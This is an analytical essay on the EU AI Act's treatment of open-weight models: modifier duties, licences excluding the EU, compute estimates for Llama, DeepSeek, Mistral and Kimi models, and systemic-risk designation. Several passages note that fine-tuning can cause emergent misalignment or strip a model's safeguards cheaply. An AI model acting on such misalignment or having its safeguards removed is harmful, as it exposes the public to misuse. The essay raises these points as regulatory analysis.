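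A firm that modifies a systemic-risk model can take on much heavier duties. Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model with about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a firm would need to use about 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP to become the provider of a modified version. The Commission presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities. The firm must notify the Commission and take on the safety duties in Article 55, and an open licence would not exempt it from any of a provider's duties. Recital 109 limits a modifier's duties to the modification, but this limit is hard to apply to safety testing because a firm can't test for dangerous capabilities without testing the whole model.

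### The case of the cheap fine-tune

When a modification falls below the threshold that would make the modifier a provider, it isn't clear that anyone is responsible for the changes. Orrick reads the guidelines as implying that the original provider is. The firm suggests that providers protect themselves by contract, for instance with reporting duties, audit rights and limits on what licensees may modify.

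That might work for a closed model with a few business customers. The developer of an open model would lose the exemption by limiting modification, and very likely by requiring reporting or audits too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) lists a stricter option, in which lawmakers require developers to restrict modifications and revoke access from those who break the rules. This assumes that the developer controls access, but developers can't revoke access to a model once someone has downloaded it.

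Orrick's reading is also doubtful for open models. The Commission treats later development as part of the original model's lifecycle only if the provider, or someone acting on its behalf, does it. A developer that doesn't know about a fine-tune can hardly have a duty to document it, and the more natural conclusion is that nobody has that duty.

Hacker and Holweg object that a test based on the amount of compute misses some of the changes that matter most. Even a small fine-tune can cause emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow set of examples changes a model's behaviour broadly and unexpectedly. Someone can also change a model's behaviour deliberately, by removing its safeguards or, in one of Hacker and Holweg's examples, by training a systemic-risk model on hate speech.

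They propose keeping the one-third rule and adding "consequence scanning", a short structured assessment of what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it crossed the compute threshold or if the scan revealed major risks. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on heavily biased data would not. They reject the stricter option of treating every fine-tune as a substantial modification until tests show otherwise, because many small firms couldn't do the testing.

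They are right about the facts. The European Commission's argument for a relative threshold supports raising the bar for larger models, but not using compute to measure whether a change is significant. The better defence of compute is that firms can calculate it in advance, whereas two firms could scan the same fine-tune and honestly disagree. The Commission also presents the high threshold as a way to let most developers build on existing models without much regulatory burden.

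How much the gap matters depends on the base model. If the base model poses no systemic risk, making the modifier a provider would achieve little. Someone who fine-tuned a small open model on hate speech and published it under an open licence would have to adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the fine-tuning data, but wouldn't have to make the model safer. A hobbyist might have no duties, because Chapter V covers only commercial activity. For systemic-risk models, provider status would bring safety duties, so the objection is much stronger. Adding a risk test for those models alone would affect far fewer firms than Hacker and Holweg's full proposal.

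Hacker and Holweg argue that a firm can be liable for harm caused by its modified model under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive or ordinary tort law, even if it isn't a provider under the AI Act. But liability only helps once someone has been harmed and can prove it.

### Building an open model into a product

A company that builds an open model into a product becomes the provider of an AI system, which is a different role from providing the model. It doesn't need a training summary for the model. It also doesn't become a model provider by adding instructions or connecting the model to a document database, since neither involves training.

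The duties of a company that builds an open model into a product depend on what the product is for. The European Commission lists risk management, logging, data governance and human oversight among the requirements for high-risk systems. Providers of these systems must also register them and supply instructions. The provider of a chatbot that isn't high-risk mainly has to make clear to users that they are talking to a machine. Providers of most other systems have no specific obligations under the Act.

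Two recruitment tools built on the same open model can face different rules. According to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026 treats a tool that ranks candidates as high-risk if its scores are the main basis for decisions, but not a tool that finds discriminatory wording in job adverts. The draft also treats a system as high-risk if the company presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't exclude high-risk uses.

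Users can take on these duties too. Hacker and Holweg give the example of an HR department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few applicants, which in their view makes the company the provider of a high-risk system. The same would apply if the company used a general-purpose assistant built on an open model. A developer that builds its open model into its own product has duties for both the model and the system.

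### Models whose licence excludes the EU

Some developers use licences to keep their models out of the EU. If a company outside the EU builds such a model into a product and sells the product in the EU, the European Commission considers the model to be on the EU market too. Under paragraphs 58 and 59 of the Commission's guidelines, the original developer is normally the provider of the model. But if the developer has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU, including integration into products meant for the EU, the company selling the product becomes the provider of the model.

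Tencent's Hunyuan licence begins with a notice that it "does not apply in the European Union, United Kingdom and South Korea", and it forbids using the model or its output there. This looks like a clear exclusion of the EU, so a company that put Hunyuan into an EU product would probably become the model's provider, as well as breaching the licence.

Meta's use policy for Llama 4 withholds the licence from people who live in the EU and companies based there, but the restriction "does not apply to end users of a product or service" containing the model. Meta therefore permits a US company to build Llama 4 into an app and sell the app to Europeans. Because Meta has not excluded such products from the EU, it probably remains the model's provider.

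In Tencent's case, a company would apparently owe documentation, a copyright policy and a training summary for a model that someone else trained, probably without access to the information it needs. Recital 109 limits the duties of those who modify a model, but this company might not have modified anything, and the guidelines set no similar limit for it. It couldn't use the open-source exemption either, because a licence that excludes whole countries doesn't qualify. In practice, the rule strongly discourages companies from using such models in EU products.

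A court might not accept the Commission's rule, because the Act defines a provider as someone who develops a model or has it developed, and a company that merely installs Tencent's model has done neither. The Commission's reason for the rule is that every general-purpose model used in the EU should comply with the Act, and that otherwise a developer could declare its model off limits in the EU and nobody would be responsible when it was used there anyway. That is a good reason for lawmakers to write the rule, but the Commission may not be able to create it through non-binding guidelines.

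The guidelines also don't settle whether a licence clause forbidding use in the EU keeps a model off the EU market when anyone there can still download the weights. The Commission treats an upload to a public repository for download "on the Union market" as placing a model on that market. A developer can argue that it isn't offering the model to people it forbids to use it. Blocking downloads from EU IP addresses would strengthen that argument, though people could easily get around the block or post copies elsewhere.

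## Which open-weight models count as posing systemic risk

A model that counts as posing systemic risk gets no exemption, even if its developer meets every condition on licensing, payment and publication. Under Article 51, a model belongs to this class if it has high-impact capabilities or if the Commission designates it. For many of the largest open-weight models, outsiders can only estimate whether they belong to it, because that depends on training records that developers often keep private.

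### High-impact capabilities

Training a model with more than 10^25 FLOP only creates a presumption that it has high-impact capabilities. The legal test is whether its capabilities "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The European Commission has set no fixed capability level for this test and expects the required level to rise as models improve.

A model trained with less than 10^25 FLOP can therefore still count as posing systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a model is classified automatically once it has high-impact capabilities. But a footnote limits the duty to notify to models that meet the compute threshold and heavily modified versions of models that already have such capabilities. The developer of an extremely capable model trained with 8 × 10^24 FLOP could lose the exemption without being required to notify. In practice, the Commission would probably designate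 such a model, so the developer would at least know its status.

It is also unclear how close to the frontier a model has to be. *Kimi K3*, an analysis in the AI newsletter Interconnects, ranked the leading labs by their best model. Moonshot came third with Kimi K3 and Z.ai fifth with GLM 5.2, both open-weight models. Moonshot's technical report placed K3 slightly behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Kimi K3部署能力突破英伟达生态，完成45纳米推理芯片原型设计* (吕, 2026). If "the most advanced models" means only the one or two best, K3 narrowly missed qualifying. But the test in the guidelines is whether a model is "amongst" the most advanced, which suggests a larger group that would have included K3 at release.

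### Notifying the Commission and contesting the classification

The two-week notification period can start before training does. Companies reserve chips long before training starts, so the Commission expects them to estimate total training compute before the main training run and to notify then if the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations. A developer may therefore have to notify months before it has a model to release. According to Recital 112 (on Mishcon de Reya's *Article 52* page), early notice is especially important for planned open-source releases because compliance measures may be harder to carry out after release.

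The notification must give the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the provider calculated it. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring its compute throughout the model's lifecycle. The Commission treats later versions built on the same main training run as one model, so their compute counts toward a single total. An update could therefore push an exempt model over the threshold a year after its first release.

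A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The usual argument would be that the model isn't among the most advanced despite its compute, and the provider has to supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark scores. The Commission also considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. The provider of a mediocre model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP would have a reasonable case in late 2026, when the best models are far ahead of those that existed when lawmakers chose the threshold.

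Safeguards don't help with this argument, because the Commission considers a dangerous model to pose systemic risk even if it has good mitigations. Article 55 already requires the provider to mitigate that risk.

Submitting arguments against the classification doesn't suspend any of the provider's duties. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the model stops being classified as posing systemic risk on the day the provider learns of the decision. An openly licensed model that meets the other conditions should then qualify for the exemption. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially.

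### Designation under Annex XIII

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. It has to consider the criteria in Annex XIII:

- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the dataset
- the training compute, or related measures such as cost and energy use
- the types of input and output
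- benchmark results and other evaluations, including the model's autonomy and the tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the annex presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
- the number of registered end users

According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, autonomy or tool use can be decisive in whether a model counts as posing systemic risk. This matters for open models now built mainly to write software and operate computers. The criteria on registered users don't fit open models well, because a company that downloads weights from Hugging Face doesn't register with the developer. A very popular open model could have few registered users, so the Commission would have to assess its reach from downloads or from the products built on it.

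When a provider's extra duties start depends on why the model was designated. If the Commission designates a model on the Annex XIII criteria, the duties start when it informs the provider. If the provider should have notified the Commission about the model and didn't, the duties date back to when the model met the condition, and the Commission can fine the provider for failing to notify. A developer that wrongly believed its model was trained with less than 10^25 floating-point operations would also have been wrong to rely on the open-source exemption from documentation.

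Under Article 52, the provider of a model designated on the Annex XIII criteria can request a reassessment six months after the designation, and again six months after each refusal. The request must give objective, detailed and new reasons. One might be that newer models are far more capable.

Article 52 has no similar procedure for a model classified because of its compute. The provider can contest the classification when it notifies the Commission, but the Act has no rule for a model that has since become outdated. An open model might therefore stay in the class for years after much better models have overtaken it, unless the Commission raises the threshold or agrees to reassess the model.

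### Estimating compute

The rule of six operations per parameter per token counts the computation in two steps of training. When a model processes a token, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes roughly twice as much computation, or about four more operations per parameter.

Most large open-weight models are now mixtures of experts. They contain many sub-networks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Kimi K3 has 896 experts and selects 16 at a time, as 吕 reports. The parameters that a model uses for a given token are its active parameters, and the estimate becomes:

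training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Two older models show how much this matters. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is dense, so all 405 billion parameters are active. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3, released five months later, has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active. DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

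6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Llama 3.1 405B was trained with almost four times the 10^25 floating-point operations above which the Act presumes systemic risk. DeepSeek-V3 used about a third of that threshold, although it has more total parameters.

The Commission's guidelines give the formula only for dense models, using the total number of parameters. Applying that version to DeepSeek-V3 would give 6 × 10^25 FLOP, about 18 times too much, and wrongly place the model in the systemic-risk class. Using active parameters is an adaptation, but it fits the more general method in the guidelines, which counts only the operations a model actually performs and so leaves out the experts that a given token doesn't use.

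Providers may estimate training compute using any method they judge accurate to within 30%. A model with an estimate of 9 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have actually used 1.1 × 10^25, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The formula covers only training on a fixed set of text, but the Commission generally expects providers to count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

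The compute used to generate synthetic data counts if the data isn't publicly accessible, even for data the developer discarded. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, fewer than training on one, because the model doesn't have to learn from the text. Suppose a model with 50 billion active parameters writes 5 trillion tokens and the developer trains a similar model on the best 1 trillion. Generating the text took 5 × 10^23 FLOP and training on the selected part took 3 × 10^23, so this stage adds 8 × 10^23 FLOP to the total. If the developer had downloaded 1 trillion public tokens instead, this stage would have added only 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

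Reinforcement learning is harder to classify because the guidelines don't mention it by name. The model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores each attempt, and the developer adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. The compute used to adjust the weights clearly counts. The compute used to generate the attempts very probably counts too, even for failed ones, since the attempts resemble privately generated synthetic data and the training couldn't work without them. The guidelines exclude the compute used to train a separate reward model to do the scoring, but they don't address the compute used to run it.

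This matters more now because developers spend a growing share of their compute on reinforcement learning. They rarely publish the number of attempts, so outsiders can't include this compute in their estimates.

### Mistral Large 4 and Kimi K3

The same formula can be turned around to show how many tokens would take a model to 10^25 FLOP:

| Model | Active parameters | Tokens needed to reach 10^25 FLOP | Tokens used in the main training run |
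|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | About 4 trillion | 15.6 trillion |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | About 45 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Mistral Large 4 | About 50 billion | About 33 trillion | No confirmed figure |
| Kimi K3 | 104 billion | About 16 trillion | Not disclosed |

Mistral AI said at the preview of Large 4 that the model had 49 billion active parameters, while Stanciuc reported 52 billion when the weights were released. With the higher figure, the model would cross the Act's threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations only slightly sooner, at about 32 trillion training tokens instead of about 34 trillion.

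That would be a lot of data but not an unusual amount. The examples in the European Commission's guidelines include two small language models trained on 36 trillion tokens each. But if Mistral used only as many tokens as DeepSeek did for V3, the main training run would have taken about 4.4 × 10^24 FLOP, well below the threshold.

The hardware gives a separate estimate. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips. Assume that each performs 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of its peak speed at the 16-bit precision common in training. The cluster then performs 3.8 × 10^18 operations per second, and

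10^25 ÷ (3.8 × 10^18) ≈ 2.6 million seconds, or about 30 days.

A month would be a short training run for a company's flagship model. If Mistral used most of the cluster for two months, the total would be near 2 × 10^25 floating-point operations. At half the assumed speed, the same run would only just reach the 10^25 threshold.

At the same assumed speed, Mistral's three weeks of reinforcement learning after the preview would have used almost 7 × 10^24 FLOP on the full cluster. The real figure is probably much lower, because reinforcement learning tends to use chips less efficiently and Mistral was serving the public preview from the same infrastructure.

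Both estimates rest on assumptions that Mistral could correct by publishing one number. Large 4's training compute is more likely than not above 10^25 FLOP. Its licence already rules out the exemption, so the question for Mistral is whether the safety duties in Article 55 apply.

Kimi K3 is a clearer case and very probably exceeds the threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Moonshot did not disclose the number of tokens, chips or chip hours, according to Wallstreetcn's *一文读懂Kimi K3 预训练*, but K3 has almost three times as many active parameters as DeepSeek-V3. Even if Moonshot used only the 14.8 trillion tokens that DeepSeek used in 2024, the main run would have taken 9.3 × 10^24 FLOP, and reinforcement learning or private synthetic data could easily have pushed the total past the threshold. K3's capabilities would also make the presumption of systemic risk hard to rebut.

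### Highly capable models below the line

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, reports in *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* that DeepSeek-V3 was the best open pretrained model of its time and used about a tenth of the compute of Llama 3, the next best. It attributes this to three techniques. The first was a better mixture-of-experts design, which lets a model store a lot of knowledge while using only a small part of its network for each token. The second was a more efficient form of attention, the mechanism by which a model relates words to each other. The third was training the model to predict several tokens at once.

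Epoch AI estimates that such improvements cut the compute needed to develop a model of a given ability to about a third each year. If that rate held from 2023 to 2026, a developer could now match a model that took 10^25 FLOP in 2023 with about 4 × 10^23, only a few times the threshold for counting as a general-purpose model. The new model would have abilities that lawmakers associated with the frontier when they set the systemic-risk threshold, though it wouldn't be among the most advanced models of 2026.

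Distillation, which trains a smaller model (the student) on the output of a larger one (the teacher), lowers the count further. The Commission's guidelines include the compute used to generate private training data with the teacher, but not the compute used to train the teacher. For example, a student with 30 billion active parameters might learn from 15 trillion ordinary tokens and 1 trillion generated by a teacher with 100 billion active parameters. Its total would be about 3.1 × 10^24 FLOP, including 2 × 10^23 for generating the teacher's tokens. The total would be the same whether training the teacher took 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP.

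If the developer instead starts from the teacher's weights, for instance by cutting a large model down to a smaller size, the compute used to produce those weights counts. The guidelines don't settle whether a model that a company distils from its own systemic-risk model is a separate model. They mention distillation as one of the techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. A student with its own main training run is probably separate.

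Test results from 2026 suggest that smaller models can be strong in areas that matter for safety. On a cybersecurity index from Artificial Analysis, which measures how well models find, reproduce and patch software flaws, Mistral AI reports 57% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, 51% for Large 4 and 41% for Kimi K3. GLM-5.3 Flash scores 50%, against 36% for GLM-5.3. Developers generally use names like "Flash" for smaller, cheaper versions, so the two Flash models probably took less compute than the flagships. The scores may understate some models' abilities, because a model that refuses to attack software does badly even if it is capable of doing so. They still show that a regulator can't use size to rank open models by cyber ability.

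The Commission can deal with such models through designation. Whether compute should be the main test at all is a separate dispute.

### Undisclosed compute

When developers disclose too little about training compute, researchers have to infer it from performance. For *Models over 1e25 FLOP*, Epoch AI looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest models known to have passed the 10^25 FLOP threshold, drawn from the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It also checked Chinese leaderboards for models that beat ones trained with slightly less than 10^25 FLOP. It then estimated each candidate's training compute.

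Screening models by benchmark scores is a sensible way to find candidates, but an efficient model can pass the screen with far less than 10^25 FLOP of training compute, as DeepSeek-V3 probably would. As training becomes more efficient, benchmark scores become a less reliable indicator of compute.

A developer's budget isn't a reliable guide either. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in one year as MiniMax and Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, combined. That gap doesn't show that Zhipu's GLM-5.3 is below the threshold, because 10^25 FLOP of compute is no longer very expensive. At the speed and 50% utilisation that the European Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100 chip, it takes about 5.6 million chip hours. Renting the chips at an assumed $2 an hour each would cost roughly $11 million, which a well-funded start-up could afford.

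The AI Office can ask a provider for its training records, but the system depends on providers notifying truthfully. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, describes an open letter in which three AI policy organisations, The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain, ask the EU to build the capacity to verify what providers declare, including their compute use.

### Who has accepted the status

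As of early December 2026, no developer of a leading open-weight model appears to have publicly accepted systemic-risk status for its model. This includes Moonshot (Kimi K3), Z.ai (GLM-5.3), DeepSeek (V4) and Mistral (Large 4). The Commission doesn't appear to have announced a designation of any of these models either.

Providers may have notified the Commission without saying so publicly, since Article 52 doesn't require them to make their notifications public. Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but no such list appears to be public yet. Without it, companies that build on an open model can't easily check whether its developer should have given them documentation.

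The AI Office has evidently made some classifications of its own. Mätzler reports that in its August 2026 requests for information, the Office asked providers of systemic-risk models additional questions about Article 55, so it must have decided which providers to ask. Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) reports that the requests went to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and more than 30 other providers, and that the Commission didn't publish the full list. With that many recipients, some were probably open-weight developers.

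The Chinese developers may not all have notified. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, an assessment by the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found only one Chinese provider, MiniMax, that had published a summary of its training content. Even exempt providers must publish that summary, although the deadline for older models is August 2027. A company that neglects this simple public duty may well also neglect to submit a confidential notification.

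The AI Office is closely monitoring DeepSeek over government surveillance, military applications and misuse, according to an internal document cited in MLex's *China’s DeepSeek faces EU AI Office regulatory scrutiny across range of risks*. This monitoring has no legal effect on the exemption.

Systemic-risk status matters most for GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek V4. K3 and Large 4 fail the licence test anyway, but DeepSeek uses the MIT licence for V4.1 Flash, and Z.ai has used it for earlier GLM models. For a model under that licence, classification alone could determine whether the provider is exempt or has every duty in Chapter V.

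### The threshold in December 2026

The presumption still appears to start at 10^25 FLOP. The Digital Omnibus did not change Article 51, but Article 51(3) lets the Commission change the threshold and add benchmarks and other indicators by delegated act. Parliament and the member states can block a delegated act but don't have to pass it.

Pressure to update the threshold has been growing. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the threshold within months, and that the Commission hadn't committed to an update despite requests from experts and EU governments. California's law on frontier models uses a threshold of 10^26, as Chae and colleagues note. If the EU adopted that figure, Llama 3.1 405B would no longer be presumed to pose systemic risk, and Large 4 probably wouldn't be either. Any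 openly licensed model between the two thresholds could then regain the exemption, unless its capabilities still qualified it as a systemic-risk model or the Commission designated it as one.

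## Why models with systemic risk get no exemption

A US company might release an open model that qualifies for the exemption, then release an update that takes its training compute past 10^25 FLOP. Even if the licence and download page stay the same, the company's duties under Chapter V rise from three to ten, not counting the notification, unless it persuades the Commission that its model is an exception.

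Three of the seven extra duties are ones the exemption had removed: the company has to write technical documentation, supply information to companies that build on the model, and appoint an authorised representative in the EU. The technical documentation is also longer than a smaller model's, because Section 2 of *Annex XI* requires a detailed description of how the company evaluated the model, with the results. The Code of Practice (European Commission, 2025) covers this extra material in its safety and security chapter. A company that had needed only the Code's copyright chapter now needs all three chapters.

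The representative also has more to check, because it must verify that the provider has met its safety duties under Article 55 as well as its duties under Article 53, according to the text of Article 54 on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Article 55 imposes the other four duties: evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity. Providers must evaluate their models using standardised protocols that reflect the state of the art, and must document their adversarial testing. Under recital 114, they should evaluate a model particularly before first placing it on the market. If a model crosses the systemic-risk threshold only through a later update, it is too late for that, but the provider can still test the update before uploading it.

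### The argument in the recitals

Lawmakers wrote in recital 104 that when a model presents a systemic risk, its transparency and open licence are not "a sufficient reason to exclude compliance" with the Act, as the European Commission reproduces it. They did not explain why. Recitals 102 and 110 to 112 supply most of the missing steps, and the whole argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Open models get relief because publishing the weights makes them transparent.
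2. Transparency makes up for missing information, but it doesn't make a dangerous model less dangerous.
3. The danger comes from what a model can do and how widely people use it, and an open licence reduces neither.
4. Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw or correct them.
5. If openness removed the safety duties, developers could avoid those duties by publishing their weights.

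The recitals never mention developers publishing weights to avoid safety duties, but that would be an obvious consequence of a full exemption.

### The economic reason for relief

The official rationale for the exemption is partly transparency and partly that open models contribute to research, innovation and growth. The European Commission repeats the second reason in its guidelines. A start-up gains more from a free copy of one of the best models than from one of a mediocre model, so on economic grounds alone the most capable open models should get the most relief.

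The reply is that economic benefits have to be weighed against risks, and that lawmakers never treated those benefits as decisive, since they kept the copyright duties for every open model. An exemption probably also does less to encourage releases at this scale. A December 2023 article on the legal blog Verfassungsblog put compliance costs at roughly 1% of total development costs, even for models smaller than GPT-4 and Gemini. On a $50 million project that would be $500,000, which is unlikely to decide whether a company publishes its weights.

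That estimate fits companies better than research collaborations. BigScience trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a grant of computing time. A similar project could one day reach the threshold on donated compute but have no budget for testers and lawyers. The economic objection is strongest for such projects, but it is at least as good an argument for publicly funding their safety work as for exempting them.

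### Public scrutiny as a safety measure

*Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act*, a July 2023 joint paper by Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and other open-source advocates, argues that transparency does more than supply information, because openness lets many more people find a model's flaws. Its example is Lensa, an app that turned users' photos into glamorous portraits and produced sexualised images of women. Lensa used Stable Diffusion, whose training dataset was public, so a reporter could find images in it that encouraged this behaviour.

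Scrutiny of this kind makes some models safer, but it works best on flaws that harm a model's own users. A company that learns its recruitment tool is biased has good reasons to replace the model, but someone who wants help with a cyberattack has no reason to switch from a downloaded model to a safer one. Outside scrutiny also mostly starts after release, when it is too late to withhold the weights.

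The Lensa case also depended on public training data, which the Act doesn't require for the exemption. The coalition itself accepted that openness and transparency are not "sufficient alone" to ensure good outcomes.

### Models and programming languages

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page states that systemic risks "increase with model capabilities and model reach". Lawmakers also listed other factors that affect the risk, including how a developer releases a model and the potential to remove its guardrails. A permissive licence does not change a model's capabilities and probably extends its reach.

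A restrictive licence does little to prevent misuse either. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users worked with Meta's open-weight models although the licence explicitly prohibited it.

Arthur Mensch, Mistral AI's chief executive, rejected the idea that the hazard lies in the model. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2023), he compared language models to the programming language C, which people can use to write malware. Governments ban the malware, not the language. Mensch later told TIME that open-sourcing models carried no risk and had only benefits. The French, German and Italian governments took a similar view in their joint paper of November 2023, which located the risk in the application of AI systems and not in the technology itself, according to Digital Watch's *Germany, France, and Italy reach consensus on AI Act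 with mandatory self-regulation*.

The comparison with the programming language C works well for many harms. Whether a model discriminates against job applicants depends heavily on how a company uses it, and the Act has separate rules for recruitment software. The comparison works much less well when the model supplies the skill needed to cause harm. A programmer who writes malware in C has to work out the attack first, but a sufficiently capable model can do that for someone who couldn't. Rules on use don't add much in that case, because the attacker is already breaking the law.

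In 2023 this was largely a worry about future models, and Mistral's first model had only seven billion parameters. As late as July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models. By 2026, though, Anthropic was treating the cyber abilities of its Mythos model as a hazard in themselves. Through a programme called Glasswing, it gave companies such as Amazon, Apple and Nvidia early access so that they could find and fix flaws in their software first. CEPS (2026), a Brussels think tank, estimates that open-source models match a frontier capability after about six months.

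This evidence is enough to reject the claim that a model without an application can't be hazardous. It doesn't show how much danger a particular open release adds to what attackers can already do, which matters for deciding where the exemption should end.

The Act could also set a different risk threshold for open models. According to the European Commission's *Recital 111* page, thresholds "could take into account the way the model will be placed on the market". That would allow a lower threshold for open models because people can remove their safeguards, or a higher one if the evidence showed that openness made them safer. For now, open and closed models have the same threshold.

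### Control before and after release

Lawmakers acknowledged in recital 112 that developers may find it harder to comply once they have released a model openly. Özcan and colleagues write that open weights have "no undo button". Anyone can copy them indefinitely and remove the safeguards cheaply by fine-tuning. Users can also weaken the safeguards by accident when they train a model for something else.

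A developer's lack of control over its model after release can also be an argument against the rule, because it seems unfair to make the developer responsible for reducing the model's risks for years afterwards. The coalition made a similar complaint about the Parliament's 2023 draft, saying that it assumed a developer controls the whole development chain and so created "insurmountable barriers" for open projects. An expert quoted in *Will the EU AI Act be the death of open source?* (Morrison, 2023) drew the opposite conclusion from the same lack of control, arguing that open source isn't compatible with safe deployment because there is no easy way to take responsibility for misuse.

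Both views overlook how much control the developer has before release. It chooses the training data, decides what to test for, and can delay or cancel the release. The lack of control afterwards is therefore a reason to require more work before release. It is also a good reason to adjust the later duties to what an open developer can do, but not to remove them. The European Parliament and Council made such an adjustment in 2026 for corrective measures under the ban on non-consensual intimate images.

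### Publishing weights to avoid safety duties

If an open licence removed the duties in Article 55, a company could skip its safety evaluations by uploading the weights under Apache 2.0. The company would then have fewer duties than if it had kept the weights private, even though it could no longer shut the model down.

A full exemption probably wouldn't persuade many developers of closed models to publish their weights, because few companies would give away a model that cost tens of millions just to save 1% of that on compliance. It would matter more for companies that already publish weights, such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. Their most capable models could reach the EU without mandatory testing, while closed competitors had to pay for it. Anyone could also remove the safeguards from these untested models.

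The risk of avoidance is a strong argument against a full exemption, but the open-source exemption has only ever covered first-tier duties. If lawmakers deleted the last sentence of Article 53(2), which denies the exemption to models with systemic risk, providers of those models would still have every safety duty. So the risk of avoidance can't explain why that sentence is there.

### Why the documentation duties return too

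The distinction between transparency and danger explains why an open model needs safety duties, but not why its developer should lose the documentation exemption. Suppose one open model was trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another with 1.1 × 10^25, and both developers publish the weights, a configuration file and a detailed model card. If these make up for the missing documentation of the smaller model, they should do the same for the larger one, which is presumed to be riskier but is no less transparent. Lawmakers could have kept the documentation exemption for both and relied on Article 55 to address the risk.

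Recital 104 offers no separate reason for the documentation, but there are several plausible ones.

The best reason to deny these models the exemption is that the AI Office needs facts that the weights don't contain in order to check a provider's safety work. If a model does badly on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, the Office will want to know whether the developer filtered such material out of the training data or only trained the model to refuse. Fine-tuning can undo a refusal fairly easily, while someone would have to teach the model any knowledge it lacks. The description of data curation required by Annex XI could help to settle this. The annex also covers the model's energy consumption, but its connection to systemic risk is much less clear.

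Recital 102 presumes that an open release is transparent, even when it reveals little about training. Lawmakers may also have been less willing to rely on that presumption for models with systemic risk, because missing information that a regulator can tolerate for a small model could be dangerous for one that can help people attack a power grid.

The requirement to appoint an EU representative is easier to justify. When a serious incident involves a model from the US or China, the AI Office needs someone in the EU who holds the technical documentation and must answer its questions. Since much of the representative's job is to check and keep that documentation, it would make little sense to restore the representative requirement or the documentation requirement without the other.

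The case for denying the exemption is weakest for the information that developers must give to companies that build on the model. Most of what Annex XII requires is already on a typical open model's download page. Systemic risk can spread through products, so a fuller account of a model's limitations might prevent some harm, but lawmakers could have required only that account. The duty probably adds little work, because a developer can meet it by publishing a somewhat better model card.

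Cost may also have been a factor. A company that has to evaluate a model and document its adversarial testing will already have much of the material for the technical documentation. This makes losing the exemption easier to accept, but it isn't a reason to remove it.

### What each side wanted in 2023

The Parliament's position was stricter than the final Act. It adopted its amendments in June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* summary. The amendments exempted open-source AI components, but Article 2(5e) excluded "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models, from that exemption. Article 28b placed duties on foundation models even if developers provided them "under free and open source licences", as quoted in Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?*. Open Future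 adds that an accompanying recital suggested these duties would not apply to models that developers merely shared in open repositories.

The July coalition objected to applying all of Article 28b to every model. It considered the biggest obstacle to be the requirement to set up a quality management system, because volunteer projects have neither a finished product to measure against nor staff who know the law. It also asked who would keep documentation for ten years when a project has no legal entity, as was the case for EleutherAI for almost its first three years.

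The coalition's alternative had two tiers. All foundation models on the market or in service would have baseline duties on transparency, data governance, technical documentation and risk assessment. Heavier duties would apply only to models that were commercially deployed or passed a threshold set by the AI Office. So the main open-source organisations accepted in principle that some open models should have heavier duties than others, but they also wanted uploads to public repositories not to count as placing a model on the market. Together, these proposals could have left a developer that only uploaded its weights with no duties, however capable the model was.

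Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, would have based the exemption on whether a model was released commercially. In *Grassroots innovation in open models suggested amendments to the AI Act*, the company asked lawmakers to protect sharing by independent developers and researchers while keeping "robust oversight" of commercial releases.

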